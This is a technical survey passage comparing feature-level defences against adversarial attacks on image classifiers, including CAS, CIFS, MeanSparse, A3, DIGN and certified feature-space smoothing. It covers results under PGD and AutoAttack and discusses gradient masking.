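After finding that attacked images activate channels that clean images rarely use, Bai and colleagues designed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) to turn those channels down. The module first averages each feature map to one number. From these averages, a small auxiliary classifier predicts the image's class, using a weight matrix M with one column per class. The module then multiplies every channel k by its weight for one class c:

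$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,c}\, f_k$$

In training, c is the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so c is the class the auxiliary classifier predicts. Weights near zero suppress their channels, but a negative weight goes further and reverses the channel's sign. The auxiliary classifier is trained together with the network, using its own classification loss.

An attacker can exploit this arrangement, because an error by the auxiliary classifier makes the module favour the channels of a wrong class. The paper *CIFS* reports what happened when 20-step PGD targeted different outputs of a network with two CAS modules:

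| Output under attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.5% |
| Final output and both modules | 49.8% |
| First module only | 45.3% |
| Ordinary network without CAS | 46.6% |

Accuracy on clean images was 86.7%, so the attack on the final output raised the network's accuracy. A likely reason is that the choice of column in M changes abruptly. The gradient of the final output treats the chosen column as fixed, so it doesn't account for the different weights that another predicted class would bring in. Bai and colleagues had attacked the final output and the modules together, which makes CAS look about three points better than the ordinary network. CAS does slightly worse than the ordinary network when the attack targets only the first module.

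CIFS, short for channel-wise importance-based feature selection, keeps the auxiliary classifier but uses it differently. The classifier makes a provisional prediction, and the module takes the two classes with the highest logits. It then computes how much the sum of those two logits would change if every activation in channel k rose by the same small amount. This gradient, g_k, is the channel's relevance. Finally, the module converts the relevances into multipliers that are never negative, for example with

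$$m_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,g_k}}$$

A channel with a relevance of −0.5 gets a multiplier of 0.007 and almost disappears, while one with a relevance of +0.5 gets 0.993. Another version worked better. It uses a softmax over the relevances, which concentrates the activity in a few channels.

CIFS uses the two top-ranked classes because the true class often ranks second. Under 20-step PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first for 46.6% of images and in the top two for 71.7%. CIFS reached 51.2% robust accuracy using the top two classes and 47.2% using only the top one.

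Under 100-step PGD, CIFS raised accuracy from 44.7% to 48.7%. These figures come from the end of training, when the ordinary network had overfitted to the attacks it trained on. When *CIFS* compares each network at its best point in training, the module makes almost no difference (49.5% without it and 49.8% with it), and on a larger network it lowers accuracy from 54.2% to 52.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from less overfitting, which stopping the training earlier would also achieve. Adding the module to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, lowered accuracy by five points to 43.7%.

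### Features that may still be useful

Feature separation and recalibration (FSR), a 2023 method, is meant to reduce the effect of an attack on non-robust features while recovering the useful information in them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes FSR as using a learned mask to divide the activations into a robust and a non-robust part, then recalibrating the non-robust part with extra layers. These layers add 1.3 million parameters to the 11.2 million of a ResNet-18. Because they are much like the layers the network already has, it is hard to separate the effect of recalibration from that of added capacity.

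FPCM, also from 2023, separates the low-frequency and high-frequency components of the features and changes how they are combined. Its premise is that adversarial perturbations often appear in the high frequencies. It is the later method closest to Xie and colleagues' smoothing, and it has the same limitation, since attacks on pixels are not confined to high frequencies.

EMFF (2025) looks for uncertain features instead. It uses evidential deep learning, in which a network estimates how much evidence it has for each class, and little evidence means high uncertainty. EMFF makes these estimates at several layers and uses them to refine the features. An attack that produces strong evidence for a wrong class would be a problem for this approach, because the features would then look certain.

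### Small deviations from a channel's mean

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing small variations around each channel's average activation. Its reasoning is that values near the mean are very common and so carry little information. Removing the differences between them should therefore do little harm to the network, while preventing an attacker from exploiting many small changes at once.

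The method needs no retraining. Amini and colleagues take an adversarially trained network, freeze its weights and run the training set through it once to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. Before every ReLU or similar function, they then insert the operator

$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

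All channels share one value of α. Amini and colleagues try several values and pick the one that gives the highest robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.2. The operator sets every activation between 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.5. If an attack moves an activation from 0.5 to 0.6, the operator erases the change. But if the attack moves it from 0.65 to 0.75, the output jumps from 0.5 to 0.75, so a perturbation of 0.1 grows to 0.25. The operator therefore removes small perturbations only when they stay inside the band, and it enlarges some that cross its edge.

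On balance it helped some of the most robust networks available in 2024:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L (ε = 4) | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

MeanSparse barely helps a network that has not been adversarially trained. In an ordinary ResNet-18 attacked at ε = 4, accuracy was 0.0% without the operator and 0.01% with it at α = 0.2. Adversarial training has to shrink the feature perturbation before MeanSparse can remove part of what is left.

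Whether the mean itself matters is less clear. Amini and colleagues also tried a version that sets activations near zero to zero. They prefer the mean because clean accuracy then falls more slowly as α increases, but at similar clean accuracy the two versions are about equally robust. Clean accuracy was 83.5% and robust accuracy 51.4% with α = 0.35 around the mean, compared with 83.6% and 51.6% with α = 0.25 around zero. The benefit may come from discarding small values of any kind.

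### Activations rescaled by a learned mask

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* introduces a module called A3 that scales down every channel, some much more than others. In a ResNet-18, the module comes after the last residual block. It averages each feature map to one number, then multiplies these averages by a learned matrix to get a score for each channel. A Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to a yes-or-no choice, converts the scores into a mask with values close to 0 or 1.

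The module then adds up the absolute values of all activations to get s₁, and those of the selected channels alone to get s₂. From these it calculates

$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad \text{Scale}_k = f\,m_k+(1-f)(1-m_k)$$

and produces two versions of the activations z:

$$z_{\text{att}}=z\,(1-\text{Scale}), \qquad z_{\text{amp}}=z\,(1+\text{Scale})$$

If s₁ is 1,000 and the selected channels account for half of it, f is about 0.90. The attenuated version multiplies the selected channels by 0.10 and the rest by 0.90. In the amplified version, the multipliers are 1.90 and 1.10.

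Only the attenuated version makes predictions at test time. In training, the amplified version serves as a negative example, through two additions to the loss. The first is a ranking loss:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(\text{CE}_{\text{att}}-\text{CE}_{\text{amp}},\,0\big)$$

CE is the ordinary classification loss, and CE_att is its value for the attenuated activations of an attacked image. Training penalizes the network whenever the attenuated activations do worse than the amplified ones, which pushes the mask towards channels that harm classification when they are strong. The second addition, a contrastive loss, pulls the attenuated logits of the attacked image towards those of the clean image and away from the amplified logits. A3 therefore uses the clean image as a reference during training, which Xie and colleagues did not do.

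The A3 paper also reports results for deleting channels from a trained network instead of rescaling them. Keeping only the channels that A3 attenuates most reduced clean accuracy to 32.4%. Deleting those channels left it at 85.0%, slightly higher than the 84.4% with attenuation, so the network seems to need very little from them. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 46.6% with deletion and 47.3% with attenuation. This 0.7-point difference is weak support for the argument, made in other work, that non-robust features are too useful to discard.

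### The modules under the same attacks

The same paper compares A3 with the earlier modules, using their official code. The last column covers six CIFAR-10 settings, which combine two networks (ResNet-18 and a wider one) with three forms of adversarial training. The other columns are for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training.

| Module | What it treats as removable | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Change under AutoAttack, six settings |
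|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% | – |
| CAS | Channels unimportant to the predicted class | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% | −2.1 to −0.9 |
| CIFS | Channels with low relevance | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% | −1.8 to −0.6 |
| FSR | The harmful part of non-robust activations | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% | +0.3 to +1.6 |
| FPCM | Perturbations at high frequencies | 85.51% | 49.92% | 46.14% | −2.4 to +1.9 |
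| EMFF | Uncertain features | 81.82% | 51.04% | 45.84% | −0.3 to +1.6 |
| A3 | Channels selected by a learned mask | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% | +1.4 to +3.4 |

With 10,000 test images, each difference from the baseline has a standard error of at most 0.7 points. The small losses of CAS and CIFS in the AutoAttack column could therefore be chance, but both modules lowered accuracy in all six settings, which is hard to attribute to chance. Only FSR and A3 improved robustness in all six. FPCM ranks second in the AutoAttack column but made the network less robust in three of the six settings.

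*CIFS* reports a different result for its own module, which raised accuracy from 44.0% to 46.2% on 2,000 images under a shortened AutoAttack with two of the four attacks. The A3 paper's test is more complete, but it comes from a competitor, who may have had less success training the CIFS module. The overfitting described earlier could also contribute to the difference, since the size of CIFS's advantage depends heavily on when training stops.

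MeanSparse is missing from this comparison. Amini and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with ReLU, where it raised accuracy under APGD by 1.1 points at α = 0.2. They found that APGD gives nearly the same accuracy as the full AutoAttack.

A3's gain varies most with the choice of attack, at 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. CAS gains 0.9 points under PGD and loses 0.9 under AutoAttack. FPCM's gain, however, is larger under AutoAttack, rising from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

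### When selection misleads the attack

The accuracy of the network without a module also drops by 4.8 points between the PGD and AutoAttack columns, so a drop of that size doesn't indicate gradient masking. A3's accuracy drops by 11.4 points, so PGD was much less effective at finding adversarial images for A3 than for the network without a module.

An earlier defence, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA, 2020), shows how choosing among activations can cause this. It keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Bai and colleagues note that it later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. The A3 paper attributes the failure to misleading gradients.

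Suppose a layer has two activations, 1.00 and 0.98, and keeps only the larger, setting the other to zero. The next layer multiplies the first by +1 and the second by −1, so the output is 1.00. Because the second activation is set to zero, the gradient with respect to it is also zero. But raising it by 0.03 makes it the larger of the two and changes the output to −1.01. This small adversarial change can't be detected from the gradient, but an attack that used a smoother approximation of the selection rule, or only the network's outputs, could still find it.

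MeanSparse also contains a hard rule that makes the output constant inside the band, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients and might explain part of the improvement, so they ran two further tests on a ResNet-18. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the operator raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3% at α = 0.2. They also designed an adaptive attack that raises the loss while avoiding changes to activations inside the band, since the operator would erase those changes. Accuracy under this attack was 53.6%, compared with 53.9% under ordinary 50-step PGD and 51.6% for the network without the operator. Most of the gain remained in both tests. A further check would treat the operator as if it passed gradients through unchanged, much as Athalye and Carlini did for the non-differentiable step in Pixel Deflection.

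A3 was designed to avoid hard selection, which is why its mask is differentiable. Yet its results suggest that a differentiable rule can mislead PGD more than a hard one:

| Version of the ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off for the test | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| A3 with a hard yes-or-no mask | 52.23% | 46.83% |
| A3 with the differentiable mask | 58.66% | 47.28% |

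Switching on the module, which rescales the network's activations, adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement measured under AutoAttack therefore remains when the module is off. This part must come from training with A3, which changes the weights of the other layers. Very little of the improvement comes from suppressing anything in the test image. Replacing a hard mask with a differentiable one adds 6.4 points under PGD and 0.5 under AutoAttack.

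Giving PGD more steps hardly strengthens the attack, as accuracy was still 57.0% after 100 steps. A 30-step attack with a loss based on the gap between logits reduced accuracy to 52.3%, so the usual classification loss is apparently a poor guide for attacking this network. One possible reason is that attenuation makes the network less confident, and the classification loss depends on confidence as well as on which class scores highest. Under 100-step PGD, the network's average confidence in wrong answers was 44%, compared with 64% for the ordinary network.

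The remaining three points may still hold, since AutoAttack includes Square Attack and A3 gained in all six settings. But AutoAttack targets only the final output, and the tests of CAS show that the most damaging attack may target a part of the defence that a standard attack does not. An adaptive attack on A3 might, for instance, target the scores that determine its mask.

### Random noise with learned adapters

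Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report a far larger gain. They start from a small wide residual network trained with TRADES and freeze its weights. They then insert an adapter before each ReLU. The adapter has a tiny network for each channel that adds a learned correction f(u) to every activation u, so the layer computes ReLU(u + f(u)). They train the adapters on attacked images with Gaussian noise of about 25 steps. At test time, they add fresh noise to the image and apply a bilateral filter 50 times before the network classifies it.

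Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.0% to 76.1%, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 82%. The 76.1% is higher than the 75.3% MeanSparse reached on a much larger network, but the attacks differed, because Ye and colleagues used only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack on networks with noise. They compare DIGN with standard adversarial training, TRADES and the noise-and-filter method of Stalder and colleagues, which reached 59.4%, but not with any of the modules in the table above. The A3 paper therefore remains the most recent comparison of those modules.

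The adapters do not appear to clean the features. When Ye and colleagues removed the noise at test time from a version without the filter, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.4%, well below the original network's. The robustness depends on randomness. Ye and colleagues computed the attack gradient for the same image under many noise draws and measured the gradients' similarity. The average cosine similarity was 0.43 with noise but no adapters, while with adapters the gradients were nearly at right angles, with an average absolute similarity of 0.02.

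This could be real robustness. The attacker must choose one perturbation before the network draws its noise, and if every draw calls for a different perturbation, no single choice works well. To a first approximation, the most that a perturbation can raise the average loss is

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[g]\big\|_1$$

where g is the gradient for one noise draw and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Gradients that cancel leave the attacker little to exploit. But gradients that vary this much are also hard to average accurately, so an attack with few draws may miss a weak common direction that exists. Without the bilateral filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws per step to 68.7% with 30, so some of the apparent robustness was a limit on the attacker's computation.

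With the filter, accuracy fell by less than one point over the same range, to 79.7%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter adds stable robustness, but two attacks that should be weaker than PGD reduced accuracy further. Square Attack reduced it to 75.7%, and an attack that ignored the noise and treated the filter as passing gradients through unchanged reduced it to 75.8%. By comparison, Square Attack was about eight points less effective than APGD on Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18. When attacks with no gradients or approximate ones beat an attack with exact gradients, the exact gradients are probably misleading. It is encouraging that several attacks gave similar accuracies of around 76%, but an attack designed for this combination of noise, adapters and filter may well reduce accuracy further.

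### A proven limit on how far features can move

All these results depend on the strength of the attacks. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a limit on how much any sufficiently small perturbation can change a network's features. The method adds its own random noise from a known distribution and averages over it, so the proof does not need to assume that the perturbation is noise.

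Let f(x) be the features of an image, scaled to have length 1. The smoothed features are the average over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The bound depends on how stable the original features are under this noise, which a score between 0 and 1 measures:

$$\hat S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\eta),\,f(x)\big)\big]\Big)$$

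If the perturbation δ has a Euclidean length of at most r, and Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) is greater than r/σ, then

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat S(x)\big)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The smoothed features of the attacked image must stay at least this similar to the ordinary features of the clean one.

The proof uses a known property of Gaussian averages. If we average a quantity between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise around an image, moving the image by a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹ of the average by at most r/σ. Here the quantity is the similarity to the clean features. The condition on Ŝ keeps the right-hand side positive. This matters because the smoothed features can be shorter than length 1, and rescaling them to length 1 cannot lower a positive similarity.

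For example, if noise with σ = 0.5 leaves an average similarity of 0.9, then Ŝ is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is about 1.64. The bound then guarantees a similarity of at least 0.75 for a perturbation of length 0.25, and at least 0.48 for a length of 0.5. Beyond a length of about 0.82, it gives no guarantee.

Xia and colleagues applied the method to three image encoders from models that link pictures with text, including CLIP. On their own, these encoders were too sensitive to noise for the bound to be useful. At σ = 0.5, CLIP's similarity was guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only for perturbations up to an average length of 0.10. Xia and colleagues then added a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it, and trained both on Gaussian noise while keeping the encoder frozen. This raised the average to 0.46. Ordinary denoising is useful here because the noise it has to remove is random.

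The guarantee covers much smaller changes than the attacks in earlier sections. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1. For perturbations too long for the guarantee to cover, the encoder can be tested only with attacks, and the results again depend on which attack is used. At length 8, the similarity for CLIP stayed above 0.5 on 79.8% of images under PGD, but on only 5.4% under APGD.

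Stable features also don't guarantee a stable answer. CLIP can label a picture by finding the caption whose features are most similar to the picture's. Suppose the similarity is a₁ for the best caption and a₂ for another one, and the two captions have a similarity of ρ to each other. The best caption is certain to stay ahead of the other only if the picture's features keep a similarity to their original direction of more than

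$$\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

With a₁ = 0.30, a₂ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, this threshold is 0.997. A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 is far too low to protect the answer, and the 0.75 in the example above is also too low.
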